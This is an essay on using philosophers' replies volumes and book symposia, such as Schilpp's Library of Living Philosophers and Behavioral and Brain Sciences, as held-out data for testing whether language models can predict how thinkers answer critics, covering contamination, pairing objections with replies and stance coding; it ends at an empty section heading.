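# Predicting How Thinkers Answer Their Critics: Replies Volumes and Book Symposia as Test Data

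## Books in which thinkers answer their critics, and what predicting the answers would test

A replies volume is a book in which scholars criticise one living thinker's work and the thinker answers them. Academic journals run a shorter version, the book symposium, in which a few critics discuss a new book and its author responds. Readers have mostly used these exchanges to find out what a philosopher meant, but they could also test how well a language model predicts a thinker's replies. Researchers would give the model the thinker's earlier writings and one critic's objection, withhold the reply, ask the model to predict it, and compare the prediction with what the thinker wrote.

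An exchange between the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore and Charles Stevenson, a younger American, shows what this would involve. Moore had argued since 1903 that ethical judgements are true or false whatever anyone feels about them, and that goodness is a property natural science cannot study. Stevenson thought that ethical words mainly express attitudes and influence the attitudes of others. In *The Philosophy of G. E. Moore*, edited by Schilpp (1942), he criticised an argument from Moore's book *Ethics*. Moore had argued that if "this act was right" meant only "I approve of this act", then a man who called an act right and a man who denied it would each be reporting his own feelings. Both reports could be true, so the men would have no difference of opinion. Moore thought this absurd and rejected the definition. Stevenson answered that the two men do disagree in attitude, even if they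 don't contradict each other, because they favour different things and at least one of them is trying to change the other's mind.

A forecaster who had read Moore's two books on ethics but not his reply would probably expect him to insist that the two men contradict each other. Instead, Moore granted that his argument was inconclusive. He said that he had some inclination to accept Stevenson's view and some inclination to keep his own, and that he did not know which was stronger. He called this "an honest statement of my present attitude". Yet he conceded less than that suggests. He rejected Stevenson's guess that he could not conceive of disagreement without contradictory opinions. He had always understood that a guest who wants to play poker disagrees with one who wants to hear a record, but it had not occurred to him that moral disagreement might be of that sort. He also denied that a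 man who calls Brutus's stabbing of Caesar right is *asserting* his own approval. In Moore's view, the man only implies it, as someone who says he went to the pictures on Tuesday implies that he believes he went. However, he fully retracted a separate inference in *Ethics*, calling it "a sheer mistake".

So the forecast "Moore will give ground" would be correct but would miss most of what happened. The unit of study has to be smaller than the essay. Stevenson's objection about disagreement and the passage in which Moore answers it form one *objection-reply pair*. The passage is the *held-out reply* while researchers keep it from the *predictor*. The predictor is whatever makes the forecast, which could be a language model, a scholar, the critic, or a crude rule such as "thinkers reject objections".

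### Schiller's complaint and Schilpp's Library

The Moore volume belongs to the Library of Living Philosophers, the best-known series of this kind. The series grew out of a lecture titled "Must Philosophers Disagree?", which F. C. S. Schiller, a pragmatist who had taught at Oxford, gave to a student club in Stockton, California, on 8 March 1933. Schiller complained that philosophers in controversy hardly ever understand one another or even try to, and that a "curious etiquette" forbids anyone to ask a philosopher what he means while he is still alive to answer. He said interminable disputes could have ended at once if someone had put "a few searching questions" to the living author. Paul Schilpp, who chaired the local philosophy department, was in the audience and told the story in a memoir that Koch, Cohn and Duckett published in *ICarbS, Volume 2, Issue 2* (1975), a university library's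 journal.

In a passage reprinted in The Great Ideas (2022), Schiller wrote that if philosophers chosen for their open-mindedness, honesty and good temper discussed their differences thoroughly, they could take well under five to ten years to clear away most of the questions that discredit philosophy. The Spectator's review of his book, *A Piece of Prof. Schiller's Mind* (1934), pointed out that Schiller also held that philosophical conclusions reveal more about the philosopher's psychology than about the universe. Since philosophers differ from one another, the reviewer questioned why they should be expected to agree. The objection seems a good one against Schiller, but the same doctrine is rather encouraging for a forecaster. If a philosophy expresses its author, someone who knows the author's other work well has some basis for predicting their replies.

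Two scholars in Washington persuaded Schilpp to publish books instead of the quarterly journal he had first imagined, because books would last longer. In 1938 the Carnegie Corporation gave him $2,500 for editorial costs. The first volume, on John Dewey, appeared in 1939, in time for Dewey's eightieth birthday. The Library of Living Philosophers' *John Dewey* lists seventeen contributors. Each volume was to have four parts: an intellectual autobiography (or, failing that, an authorised biography), expository and critical essays by leading supporters and opponents, the thinker's reply to them, and a bibliography of the thinker's writings. Schilpp commissioned the essays for each volume and, once he had them all, sent copies to the thinker, who read them before writing the reply.

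In the *Paul Arthur Schilpp Introduction*, which he reprinted from volume to volume, Schilpp made the unusual request that the thinker act "as both defendant and judge" in his reply. The two roles are in tension. When Moore argues as defendant that his doctrines are true, his word carries no more weight than Stevenson's. He has some special standing as judge of what his sentences meant, though an author can misremember what he meant thirty years earlier.

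Schilpp never fully shared Schiller's optimism. He expected the replies to stop only the grosser misreadings, and in his preface to the Moore volume he allowed that perhaps philosophers "must disagree". By 1975 he had gone further, writing in the memoir that thirty-seven years of the Library had shown beyond question that asking philosophers what they mean does not settle their controversies. He was not sure he would have started the series had he known this in 1933. The people who now run the Library have adjusted its purpose accordingly. Its *General Introduction and History* describes a forum for serious and often controversial discussion, and its main page describes the subjects as extending and elaborating their thought in the replies, as well as clarifying it.

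Schilpp's disappointment does little harm to the proposed test. Readers may still argue about what Moore meant after reading his reply, but it is a fact that he wrote in 1942 that his argument was inconclusive. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a paper on how to train truthful AI systems, relies on the same distinction between a claim and the fact that someone made it. "Agent A asserts x" is true or false regardless of the status of x, so a predictor has to get the assertion right but does not have to settle the ethical question. The Library's remark about elaboration is more troublesome. If thinkers work out new positions while they write their replies, the answer did not exist before the critic wrote, and the predictor cannot find it in the earlier books.

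### Language models, training data and hidden answers

A language model is a program that continues text. It contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which developers tune using a very large body of writing, called the *training data*. The program repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, and after each prediction a procedure slightly adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions. If someone gives the finished model Moore's *Ethics* and Stevenson's essay and asks how Moore will respond, the model continues the text with a reply.

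*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), an experimental study of text that models produce, argues that next-token prediction describes a mechanism and does not tell anyone in advance what the results will be. The same argument applies here, so we cannot assume from the mechanism that such a continuation will only be plausible prose. Moore could plausibly have given dozens of replies in 1942, from a stiff defence to a full retreat. Whether a model can pick out the one he printed is an open question.

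The reply may already be in the model's training data. According to *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), every contemporary language model has encoded in its weights a facsimile of the world's philosophical literature, including commentary and popular articles. That may overstate how faithful the copy is, but even a poor copy could contain the reply. For example, one sentence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) reports Moore's concession that Stevenson's view had as good a claim to truth as his own. A model trained on this sentence could reproduce the concession without inferring anything from Moore's earlier work, and its answer would look exactly like a successful prediction.

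For this reason, people who build predictive models test them on held-out data, meaning cases that weren't used to build the model. For example, a program that stores ninety exchanges word for word would score ninety out of ninety when tested on those same exchanges, but it might be useless on the ninety-first. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to a related problem, whether language models' choices reflect the preferences that someone intended them to have. It compares a fitted account, which estimates both the models' actual preferences and their lapses in decision-making, with an account in which the agent acts perfectly on the intended preferences. The fitted account predicted held-out decisions better. This result would have meant much less if the two had been compared only on the choices used for fitting,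 because an account with more adjustable parts can nearly always be made to match choices that are already known.

A researcher testing whether a model can predict a thinker's reply to critics has to keep that reply out of both the material given to the model and the model's training data. Moore's reply is easy to leave out of the material but nearly impossible to keep out of the training data. Contamination, the exposure of the predictor to the reply or to accounts of it, therefore needs separate treatment.

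### What the exchanges offer as data

Researchers who want a model to stand in for a person usually write the questions themselves. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes the usual prompt, which consists of a description of the person or group, a stimulus such as a short story, and the questionnaire. Some studies have found that the models' answers agree with those of human participants. But the paper also shows that different models can give substantially different answers. When two models disagree about what one person would say, at least one of them is wrong, and only the person's own answer can show which. For most questions a researcher might invent for a philosopher, no such answer exists. Replies volumes usually include the philosopher's own answers to the critics, though a few were published without a reply.

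The researcher also does not choose the question, and so cannot drift, perhaps without noticing, towards questions that the model handles well. The critic chose it for reasons that had nothing to do with language models. The critic may not have been fully independent of the thinker, however. Schilpp kept the right to invite contributors, assigned each a part of the thinker's work, and left them free to say what they liked about it. Einstein, the subject of the 1949 volume, refused to take any part in the selection. Schilpp recalled in the memoir that other philosophers were less scrupulous, and in some cases he himself asked the subject for advice.

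It also helps that the critics sign their essays and know the field. Stevenson turned to philosophy as a student at Cambridge partly through his acquaintance with Moore, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, and by 1938 he had published three articles on ethics in the journal *Mind*. His essay breaks Moore's argument into numbered steps and names the steps that he thinks fail. A researcher can therefore check whether Moore answered each objection, which is much harder with a vague complaint. The bibliography lists what the predictor should read. The one for Moore runs to November 1942, and Moore helped to compile it. The autobiography needs more care because it comes from the same book as the reply and may reveal part of the reply.

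Other recent work tests models on philosophy without asking them to predict a particular person's answer. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) measures how well models judge philosophical arguments. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), models repeatedly attack a definition with counterexamples and then repair it, which made the definitions longer but not reliably better. Both tasks reward good philosophy. Predicting Moore's answers is a different skill, and a model might lose marks for giving Stevenson a better answer than Moore did.

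### The words printed, the belief held, the considered view

A successful forecast could be right about any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

*The printed words* are the safest target because anyone can check them in the volume, but they still need interpretation. When the physicist Henry Margenau objected that Einstein seemed committed both to rationalism and to extreme empiricism, Einstein replied that the remark was "entirely correct" and explained why a physicist moves between the two. He was defending himself, even though he said he agreed with his critic.

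*The belief held at the time* has to be inferred from the words. Moore's phrase about an honest statement is some evidence of what he believed, and it is hard to see what he would have gained by pretending to be undecided about his most famous doctrine. Other thinkers have had more to gain from pretending. According to the Library's own history, all participants knew their exchanges would be seen as the final word, and a thinker who writes for posterity may be firmer or more gracious in print than in private. The reply alone cannot settle what the thinker believed, but letters, drafts and later books sometimes can.

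*The considered view* is what the thinker would endorse after full reflection on the objection, which is hard to identify in Moore's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that shortly after the volume appeared, he returned to his old position and said he could not imagine what had induced him to think of abandoning it. Further reflection may have brought him back to what had been his considered view all along. Or he may no longer have had clearly in mind the considerations that moved him in 1942, since being unable to imagine why he had doubted his position doesn't clearly show that he had answered the doubt. I know of no way to decide between these readings from the remark alone, and a study should not claim to do so.

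The forecast "Moore will stand by his earlier view" is false of the words he printed, almost certainly false of what he believed in 1942, and quite possibly true of his considered view. Researchers have to say beforehand which of these they are forecasting, because the score depends on it.

Someone who forecasts Moore's considered view can also substitute their own opinion about who won the argument, because nobody can observe the considered view. Brand Blanshard, in the Gifford Archives' *Chapter VIII. Emotivism*, quotes J. D. Mabbott's complaint about a similar mistake by philosophers who analyse what ordinary people mean. They begin with what a speaker means, move to what the speaker would mean if he were clear, and finish with what he would say if his errors were corrected and his view were true.

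### Why predict a reply if the hope is to predict reflection

Some people hope that an AI could one day work out what a thinker would endorse given more time, more information and better objections. Living people can partly check such inferences. In an experiment in *From Weights to Words* (2026), a model inferred a participant's values from choices between films or between courses of action in moral dilemmas and stated them in plain language. The participant could then affirm or remove each one. Moore is dead and can't do this, but he left a record of one step of reflection. A capable critic raised a possibility that, by Moore's own account, had never occurred to him, and he wrote down what he thought of it.

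A model that can predict what a thinker would believe after long reflection should presumably be able to predict their response to a single objection. If it cannot tell which objections would trouble Moore and which he would dismiss, there is little reason to trust its account of what he would believe after considering a hundred of them. A defender of the model could point out that Moore returned to his old view, and argue that the model was right about his final view and wrong only about a temporary change. That defence may be sound in a single case. It becomes less convincing across many thinkers and objections, unless there is other evidence that the model predicts final views correctly.

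Success at predicting replies would prove less than failure, because a model could score well by learning philosophers' habits in controversy, such as seldom retracting a central doctrine, without being able to predict what would persuade any of them. The test is informative when the same thinker yields to one objection and resists another, as Moore did with Stevenson, because a general habit cannot predict both replies.

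## Choosing the exchanges and cutting them into objection and reply pairs

Moore's answer to Stevenson supplies only a few objection-reply pairs, all from one thinker. A study would need many more, so researchers have to find books and journals in which thinkers answer named critics, then divide the texts into pairs without favouring any forecast. The editors of these exchanges made choices, sometimes decades ago, that affect both steps.

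### Where the exchanges are

The Library of Living Philosophers is the obvious place to start. Its *Volumes* page lists thirty-four books, from Dewey in 1939 to Hilary Putnam in 2015, and library catalogues record two more, on Umberto Eco (2017) and Julia Kristeva (2020). The books have tended to grow. Dewey's had seventeen contributors and Bertrand Russell's had twenty-one, while *The Philosophy of Hilary Putnam*, edited by Auxier, Anderson and Hahn, has twenty-six chapters. In *The Philosophy of Julia Kristeva*, which runs to 908 pages, Kristeva replies to thirty-six people. These four volumes average twenty-five essays. At least three of the thirty-six volumes lack a written reply, so if that average holds for the rest, the series contains roughly 800 essays that a thinker had the chance to answer. Amazon sells the volumes, and the Open Library record for *The philosophy of Bertrand Russell*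 (1944) gives an Internet Archive number, which suggests that a scan exists.

Some of these essays contain little criticism. In the memoir that Koch and colleagues published, Schilpp recalled asking William Kilpatrick, one of Dewey's closest friends and disciples, to suggest contributors for the Dewey volume. The Library of Living Philosophers lists Kilpatrick himself among the seventeen contributors, with an essay on Dewey's influence on education. An essay like that may yield no objections, so the number of essays is a poor guide to the number of pairs.

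Wiley's series Philosophers and Their Critics follows a similar plan in shorter books of new essays, gathered by academic editors. *McDowell and His Critics* has ten contributors, and Bokus' *Philosophers and their Critics*, a bookseller's list of the series, gives thirteen essays for the volume on Ruth Millikan. The seventeenth and newest volume is *Kornblith and His Critics* (2025), edited by Joshua DiPaolo and Luis Oliveira. Hilary Kornblith argues that philosophers should study knowledge with the help of cognitive science and rely less on introspection. In the publisher's contents list, fifteen essays run from page 3 to page 272, and Kornblith answers them in one chapter on pages 275 to 296. That averages about eighteen pages for each critic and a page and a half for each answer. The publisher's abstract in a library record for DiPaolo's *Kornblith and his critics* gives sixteen essays,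 so researchers should count from the finished book.

They should also check when a book first became available. The German bookseller Schweitzer dates the PDF of the Kornblith volume to September 2025 and another e-book format to October, while the paperback was due on 13 November. The earliest date is the one to use when looking for replies too recent to be in a model's training data.

The critics in the Münster Lectures are staff and students at the University of Münster, where the philosophy department has invited a well-known philosopher to give an evening lecture every year since 1997. According to the synopsis at the bookshop Powell's, the guest also attends a colloquium with them for one or two days. Their papers and the guest's replies are then published as a book. The publisher's page, *About this book series*, describes the lectures as an opportunity especially for young researchers.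 OverDrive's *Münster Lectures in Philosophy* lists seven volumes from 2015 to 2024. The one on Ernest Sosa, edited by Bahr and Seidel (2016), has seven papers by teams of two or three people, and *Peter van Inwagen*, edited by Jansen and Näger, has eleven papers with a reply to each. E-books at Schweitzer range from about €43 to €139.

The Münster critics come from the host department, so the guest has less opportunity to influence their selection than the subject of a Schilpp volume had. But the guest has probably already discussed the objections with their authors in person, and may be gentler with a student than with a rival. The critics in different volumes also overlap. Ludger Jansen, for example, co-wrote a paper on Sosa and then edited the van Inwagen volume. Publication can also be slow. Sally Haslanger gave the lectures in the winter of 2019, but the 176-page *Themes from the Philosophy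 of Sally Haslanger* did not appear until 2024.

Festschrifts, books that colleagues and former students write in a scholar's honour, sometimes include the scholar's replies. W. V. Quine answered the contributors to *Words and Objections* (1969), and Donald Davidson answered those in *Essays on Davidson* (1985). Many festschrifts contain no replies, so researchers would have to check each one. The contributors also have an obvious reason to be kind to the scholar they are honouring.

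Book symposia in journals are shorter and more current than replies volumes. Thomas Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) answers three critics in fourteen pages of the December issue of *Philosophical Studies*. Some journals also run symposia on a single article. In *AI Survival Stories*, published on 25 December 2025, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply in turn to each critic of their paper on whether humanity will survive advanced AI. The reply is free to read, but its licence doesn't allow others to share adapted versions, so a team that wants to publish its cut-up pairs should ask permission first. The reply also has three authors, so it may not match what any one of them would have written alone.

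*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (BBS) prints a long "target article" with many short commentaries and one response. Its rules, in Cambridge University Press' *Preparing your materials*, limit a target article to 14,000 words and a commentary to 1,000, or 2,000 when the subject is a book. People who want to comment submit a proposal naming their topic and relevant expertise, and the journal accepts full commentaries only from those it has invited. The response should be 6,000 to 9,000 words but never more than half the length of the target article, so it can't exceed 7,000 words if the article keeps to its limit. That is still generous by the standards of this literature. If twenty critics used their full 1,000 words and the authors replied in 7,000, the authors would have about one word for every three of criticism, whereas Kornblith had about one page for every twelve.

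BBS would supply many pairs quickly, and Cambridge publishes the exchanges online. But its authors are usually defending one article, often as a team, and most are scientists. The Library is better suited to a study of individual philosophers with a lifetime of earlier writing. Recent symposia are useful for testing a model on replies it has not seen. A study could reasonably use all three if it reports their results separately.

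### Thinkers who refused, and replies that never came

Every thinker in these collections agreed to be criticised in print. The memoir in Koch and colleagues names several others who refused or withdrew. In 1948 Schilpp visited Martin Heidegger at his cottage in the Black Forest to propose a volume. Heidegger repeatedly and flatly refused, and Schilpp spent more than twenty-six years asking Heidegger's friends and disciples to persuade him. Henri Bergson approved of the series but declined in 1939 because of poor health. Benedetto Croce agreed to a volume but withdrew when it had not appeared six months later, although he had not yet sent in his autobiography. Étienne Gilson and Jacques Maritain each withdrew about nine months after agreeing in writing. Maritain cited his health and six or seven books he still wanted to write.

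These absences don't all bias a study in the same way. Bergson's absence through illness is little evidence of how he would have treated an objection. Heidegger's refusal probably reflects his attitude to critics. Ludwig Wittgenstein died before Schilpp could ask him, but his pupils all agreed that he would have said no, and that refusal might have reflected his attitude too. A model that predicts replies well in the Library may do much worse with thinkers who regarded most criticism as beneath them, because it has been tested only on people who were willing to reply. Chance also affected who took part. Einstein first turned Schilpp down, saying he was a scientist, but changed his mind after they had talked about world politics for an hour and a half.

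Critics could also decline to contribute. Schilpp remembered only one refusal among the people he invited to write about Dewey, from Hu Shih, China's ambassador to the United States. But his memoir also describes a philosopher who pushed him aside at a conference and said he had no time to waste on such an ill-conceived idea. That man later wrote the only negative reviews of the early volumes that Schilpp ever saw. He may have been hostile to the project rather than to Dewey, but the book still lost a severe critic.

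The Library's choice of subjects narrows the sample further. When Schilpp asked a meeting of philosophers to endorse the series in 1939, Morris Cohen moved to shelve the proposal because Schilpp alone would decide who got a volume. After the Russell volume appeared in 1944, Schilpp set up an advisory board and promised not to announce any subject who had only a bare majority of its votes. The Library's *Mission and Principles* states that nearly every volume in the first eighty years was about a university professor of philosophy. The Library now favours "public philosophers", whose ideas have influence outside universities. It also seeks to record what great thinkers thought "during their maturity", so a study based on it will show little about how younger philosophers answer objections.

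Some planned or published volumes have no reply to predict. The Whitehead volume lacks one, and Ernst Cassirer died before he had seen any of the essays about him. Jean-Paul Sartre agreed to a volume in 1973, but he could not read the essays because his eyesight was failing. According to the Library of Living Philosophers' *Jean Paul Sarte* page, the editors instead used taped interviews, which were translated, edited and arranged to resemble the usual format. In 2004 Southern Illinois University announced a volume on Martha Nussbaum for 2008, but it is not among the thirty-six that have appeared. According to the publisher's description of the Philosophers and Their Critics volume on Derek Parfit, reproduced by the bookshop BookHero, his responses would appear in two later books, *Practical Realism* and *The Metaphysics of the Self*. Parfit died in 2017 without publishing a book under either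 title.

Researchers should not record any of these cases as "no answer", because that label should mean that a thinker read an objection and did not reply to it. Cassirer had no such opportunity, so they should leave his volume out. Sartre's interviews might be useful for other purposes, but in them he was answering an interviewer's questions, not the printed essays.

For the volumes that remain, researchers should note whether the subject, unlike Einstein, helped pick the critics. If thinkers who helped pick their critics concede more often than those who didn't, the reason may be that their critics were friendlier.

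### The printed objection may not be the one the thinker answered

Schilpp asked each contributor for two copies of the essay, so the thinker replied to one while the editor prepared the other for the printer. According to the Library of Living Philosophers' account of its current practice, contributions commonly go through "many drafts and revisions". Neither Schilpp nor his successors say that critics changed their essays after the thinker had read them, but the procedure would have allowed it. Critics could also, in principle, have made changes at the proof stage. Schilpp normally read two sets of galley proofs, which are trial printings used for marking corrections, and he and two colleagues read seven for the volume on Rudolf Carnap.

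A critic may misquote the thinker, learn of the mistake from the reply and correct it before the book goes to press. If the reply isn't revised too, the thinker will be complaining in print about a misquotation that the printed essay doesn't contain. A predictor that has only the printed essay can't foresee the complaint and will lose marks for missing it. A critic who has seen the reply may also add a sentence anticipating the thinker's defence, which gives the predictor part of the answer.

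The same thing could happen at BBS, where authors see each invited commentary as it comes in, before the editor formally reviews and accepts it. If the editor then asks for changes, the authors may already have drafted a reply to the earlier version.

Researchers can catch some of these cases by checking every quotation and page reference in the reply against the printed essay. If the thinker quotes words that the essay doesn't contain, researchers should put the pair in a separate group and report results with and without it. For early volumes, the archives may also help, because Schilpp deposited boxes of correspondence and manuscripts in the Morris Library at Southern Illinois University. If the copies that thinkers received have survived, researchers could compare them with the printed text.

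A few essays are safer because the critic had died. The 2015 Putnam volume includes chapters by Richard Rorty, who died in 2007, and Michael Dummett, who died in 2011. Neither could have changed an argument in response to anything Putnam wrote after those dates, though an editor could have.

Slow production also creates a problem with dates. The Carnap manuscript sat at the publisher for more than fifteen months before Schilpp moved the series to another firm. If a thinker publishes an article during such a delay, after finishing the reply, the article may repeat what the reply says. A researcher who gives the predictor everything published before the book would then be giving it the answer. The predictor's reading list should stop at the date the thinker wrote the reply, or the best estimate of that date.

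### Three ways of arranging a reply

Dewey answered all seventeen contributors in one continuous essay, "Experience, Knowledge and Value: A Rejoinder". Radhakrishnan's *Reply to critics* (1952) answers his contributors in fifty-six pages. In a continuous reply, the thinker can discuss a topic once and may not always name the critic who raised an objection. The coder then has to decide whose objection a passage answers, and two careful coders may disagree.

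Cutting a book into pairs is much easier when the thinker replies to each essay separately. McDowell, van Inwagen, and Cappelen and his co-authors all did this, as did Alvin Goldman in *Goldman and His Critics*, edited by McLaughlin and Kornblith (2016). This layout also pushes the thinker to say something to every critic. Goldman would have written at least a polite paragraph about an essay that Dewey could have left unanswered. A predictor could earn some credit just by knowing which layout a book uses, so researchers need to record the layout for every pair.

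The contents lists for the Library's Dewey and Russell volumes show a single reply at the end of each book. The website pages for both carry the note "Replies follow essays", which can be misread as meaning that a reply follows each essay.

BBS encourages authors to arrange their response by theme. In *Replies to commentaries on beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) grouped their critics under three headings: those who doubted that there was a problem, those who doubted the proposed solution, and those who accepted it. In their target article, they had argued that social scientists learn too little by running experiments one at a time. They proposed first mapping all the ways experiments on a topic could differ, which they called a design space, and then sampling from it.

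Cambridge University Press asks authors to cite every commentary at least once and to put each commentator's name in bold where it first appears in a paragraph. The bold names make passages easy to find. But authors can satisfy the citation rule by placing a commentary in a group of similar ones, so a commentator's name in the response doesn't show that the authors answered that commentator's objection.

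### Cutting an exchange into pairs

The first step is to list the objections in each essay before reading the reply. Someone who already knows which points the thinker answered will tend to notice those points in the essay and overlook others, which makes the thinker seem more responsive than they were. Two people should make their lists independently and settle any differences before either reads the reply.

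The coders need a rule for deciding where one objection ends and another begins. They can treat two criticisms as separate if the thinker could consistently accept one and reject the other. For example, Kellen and his co-authors made two criticisms of the target article by Almaatouq and colleagues. They argued that single experiments have worked well in some fields, such as the study of human memory, and that inconsistent results may have explanations other than the one-at-a-time method, such as conditions that nobody has noticed. Almaatouq's team could have accepted the first and rejected the second, so the commentary contains two objections. For each objection, the coders should record the page, the claim under attack and the critic's reason, using the critic's own words as far as possible. They should leave out praise and summary, and count a question only if it implies that something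 is wrong or missing.

The next step is to find the passage that answers each objection and mark where it begins and ends. This is easy here because Almaatouq and colleagues took the two points in order. They conceded that research on working memory is among the clearest successes of the usual method, but argued that even this field has had trouble combining its results, and supported this by quoting a paper that Kellen's team had cited. They then described the alternative explanations for inconsistent results as symptoms of the failure they had written about. Other answers are harder to spot. David Mandel had objected that social behaviour may depend on so many causes that nobody can generalise about it. In their answer to him, Almaatouq and colleagues mention in brackets that Olsson and Galesic had raised similar issues. A coder who searched only the paragraphs about Olsson and Galesic's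 main objection would miss that remark.

Before recording silence, coders should reread the whole reply, including any general remarks at the beginning, and note any reason the thinker gives for not answering. Almaatouq's team warned at the outset that they could not address every point, so an unanswered objection in their response may only mean that they ran out of space. Some thinkers explicitly decline to discuss a point or refer the reader to another book. Neither is quite silence, so the coder should keep the thinker's words and let whoever assigns the stance code decide. A single dismissive sentence counts as an answer, but coders should record its length, because such a short answer contains very little to compare with a detailed forecast.

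Answers that cover several critics at once need more care. In one part of their response, Almaatouq and colleagues answer ten commentaries that doubt whether anyone could construct a design space. Olsson and Galesic asked where its dimensions would come from. Gollwitzer and Prager warned that it might be infinitely large. Dubova and her co-authors warned that fixing a list of dimensions too early would discourage researchers from finding new ones. Almaatouq and colleagues replied to the whole group that constructing the space is an unsolved problem, that dimensions can be added or dropped as results come in, and that most of these difficulties affect ordinary experiments too.

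The coders should break this answer into separate claims and match each to the objections it addresses. The claim about adding dimensions directly answers Dubova's team, while the comparison with ordinary experiments better fits Gollwitzer and Prager's objection. The coders should also label all the resulting pairs as sharing one passage. Otherwise, a model that correctly predicted the general line of the answer would get credit ten times for one success. Researchers also need the label to avoid giving the model one of the ten pairs as a worked example and testing it on another, since the example would reveal most of the held-out reply.

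Finally, the coders should look at any passages in the reply that answer no listed objection. The coders may have missed an objection, the critic may have removed one after the thinker answered it, or the thinker may have wanted to write about something else. Coders can add a missed objection at this stage, but they should mark it as a late addition because they found it while reading the reply.

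### What happens to twenty-one critics of Russell

The sociologist Ellsworth Faris reports in *Review of The Philosophy of Bertrand Russell edited by P.A. Schilpp* that the 1944 volume's twenty-one essays take up some 650 pages. Russell answers the critics one by one in about 60 pages total, so the average essay runs to about 31 pages and the average reply to just under three.

Suppose that each essay contains ten objections and that a page holds 400 words. Both numbers are invented for illustration. If Russell writes two pages on the objection that interests him most, he has about 340 words left for the other nine, or fewer than forty words each. He can answer each of those in a line or two, or he can answer a few properly and ignore the rest. On these assumptions the volume would contain 210 objections, of which perhaps only twenty or thirty would have an answer long enough to test a detailed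 prediction.

Russell's brevity was partly deliberate. According to Faris, Schilpp reported Russell's surprise that "over half of the authors" had misunderstood him, although he had always tried to write clearly. Faris inferred that Russell thought it hopeless to explain himself again and decided to write no more than seemed necessary. If Faris was right, Russell thought many of the objections he passed over were confused, and it would be wrong to count his silence as agreement. But the remark doesn't identify the critics who misunderstood him, so a coder can record a charge of misreading only where Russell makes one in the reply itself.

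Russell also didn't always think his answers through. He described Boyd Bode, who had written about his views on education, as the only one of the twenty-one contributors he recognised as an enemy. Faris thought that Russell failed to understand Bode and that his reply was hardly fair, so a good forecast of the reply would have to reproduce that unfairness.

Kurt Gödel's essay on Russell's mathematical logic, in the Library of Living Philosophers volume on Bertrand Russell, reached Russell after he had finished his replies. He added a short note saying that he had not worked on the subject for about eighteen years and had no time to return to it, and that many of Gödel's criticisms were very probably justified. Marking every objection "no answer" would treat the manuscript's late arrival as Russell's decision not to answer. Marking them all as concessions would also be wrong, since he had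 not worked through the arguments. It is better to keep the note, record why it is so short, and leave Gödel's objections out of the test.

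## Classifying what a reply does, and allowing for manners and format

After matching an objection with any passage that answers it, coders record the thinker's response using one of five *stance codes*: rejection, charge of misreading, partial concession, full concession or no answer. The codes let researchers compare replies on very different subjects, such as Moore's on ethics and Einstein's on physics. Choosing a code takes care, because thinkers often thank and praise critics before contradicting them.

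### How philosophers and scientists answer objections

Michael Cholbi, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, wrote the handout in Daily Nous' *How Philosophers Respond to Objections* for students and other interested readers. A philosopher whose position meets an objection can deny the objection, deflect it by arguing that it is irrelevant to the position, absorb it by accepting it and keeping the position anyway, or modify the position to escape it. Cholbi ranks these strategies from combative to conciliatory and doesn't claim that the list is complete. One reader of the site pointed out that it omits withholding judgement, which philosophers sometimes do when an objection depends on a possibility they had not considered. The reader thought this was more likely in talks than in print, but Moore did it in print in 1942.

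Researchers who study peer review use finer labels. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, publishes the reviews of each submitted paper and the authors' replies. In *DISAPERE*, Kennard, O'Gorman and colleagues (2021) had computer science graduate students label every sentence in 506 pairs of reviews and replies from 2019 and 2020. The labels include conceding a criticism, rejecting it, and mitigating it, which means accepting it but arguing, for example, that other merits outweigh it. In *Exploring Jiu-Jitsu Argumentation for Writing Peer Review Rebuttals*, Purkayastha, Lauscher and Gurevych (2023) reused these texts, concentrating on the sentences that answer negative comments, to build JITSUPEER, a dataset meant to help inexperienced authors write replies.

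| Label | Share of all reply sentences, Kennard and colleagues | Share of sentences answering negative comments, Purkayastha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Concede criticism | 2.70% | 3.69% |
| Mitigate criticism | 2.43% | 3.31% |
| Reject criticism | 10.37% | 15.57% |
| All labels for dispute, including the two above | 15.77% | 22.04% |

Of the sentences that concede, mitigate or reject a criticism, about 17% concede in the first column and 16% in the second. Both columns describe the same exchanges, so the close match is not independent confirmation. The figures also count sentences, while a study of replies would count objections. An author can concede a point in one sentence but may need five to reject one, so authors probably conceded a larger share of the objections than of the sentences. They could also yield to a criticism without explicitly conceding it, by making the change a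 reviewer had asked for, which a philosopher answering critics of a thirty-year-old book can't do. Sentences reporting such changes make up 8.58% of the first column's total and 9.70% of the second's.

Neither team used a label for evasion. *RbtAct* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did, in a much larger set of 75,542 comments and replies from ICLR 2024. GPT-5, a language model, sorted the replies into five categories, and its choices matched the human labels 89% of the time. In 44.3% of the pairs, the authors pointed to a change they had already made. In 41.1% they defended the paper without changing it, and in only 1.8% they deflected or reframed the comment. That last figure may miss some evasion, because the team discarded any comment for which it found no plausible reply.

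Silence seems to be much more common than open evasion. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, found that authors took no part in the discussion of about 20% of reviews in 2024 and 27% in 2025. The researchers also used a language model to label evasive replies, and found that reviewers who received one tended to leave their scores unchanged.

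These rates depend on the kind of criticism. In Wu and colleagues' data, authors defended themselves without making changes against 53.5% of comments about theory but only 23.4% of comments about writing. Objections to a philosopher's arguments are more like comments about theory, so a forecaster who applied the overall rates to philosophers would probably overestimate how often they concede.

### Choosing a code

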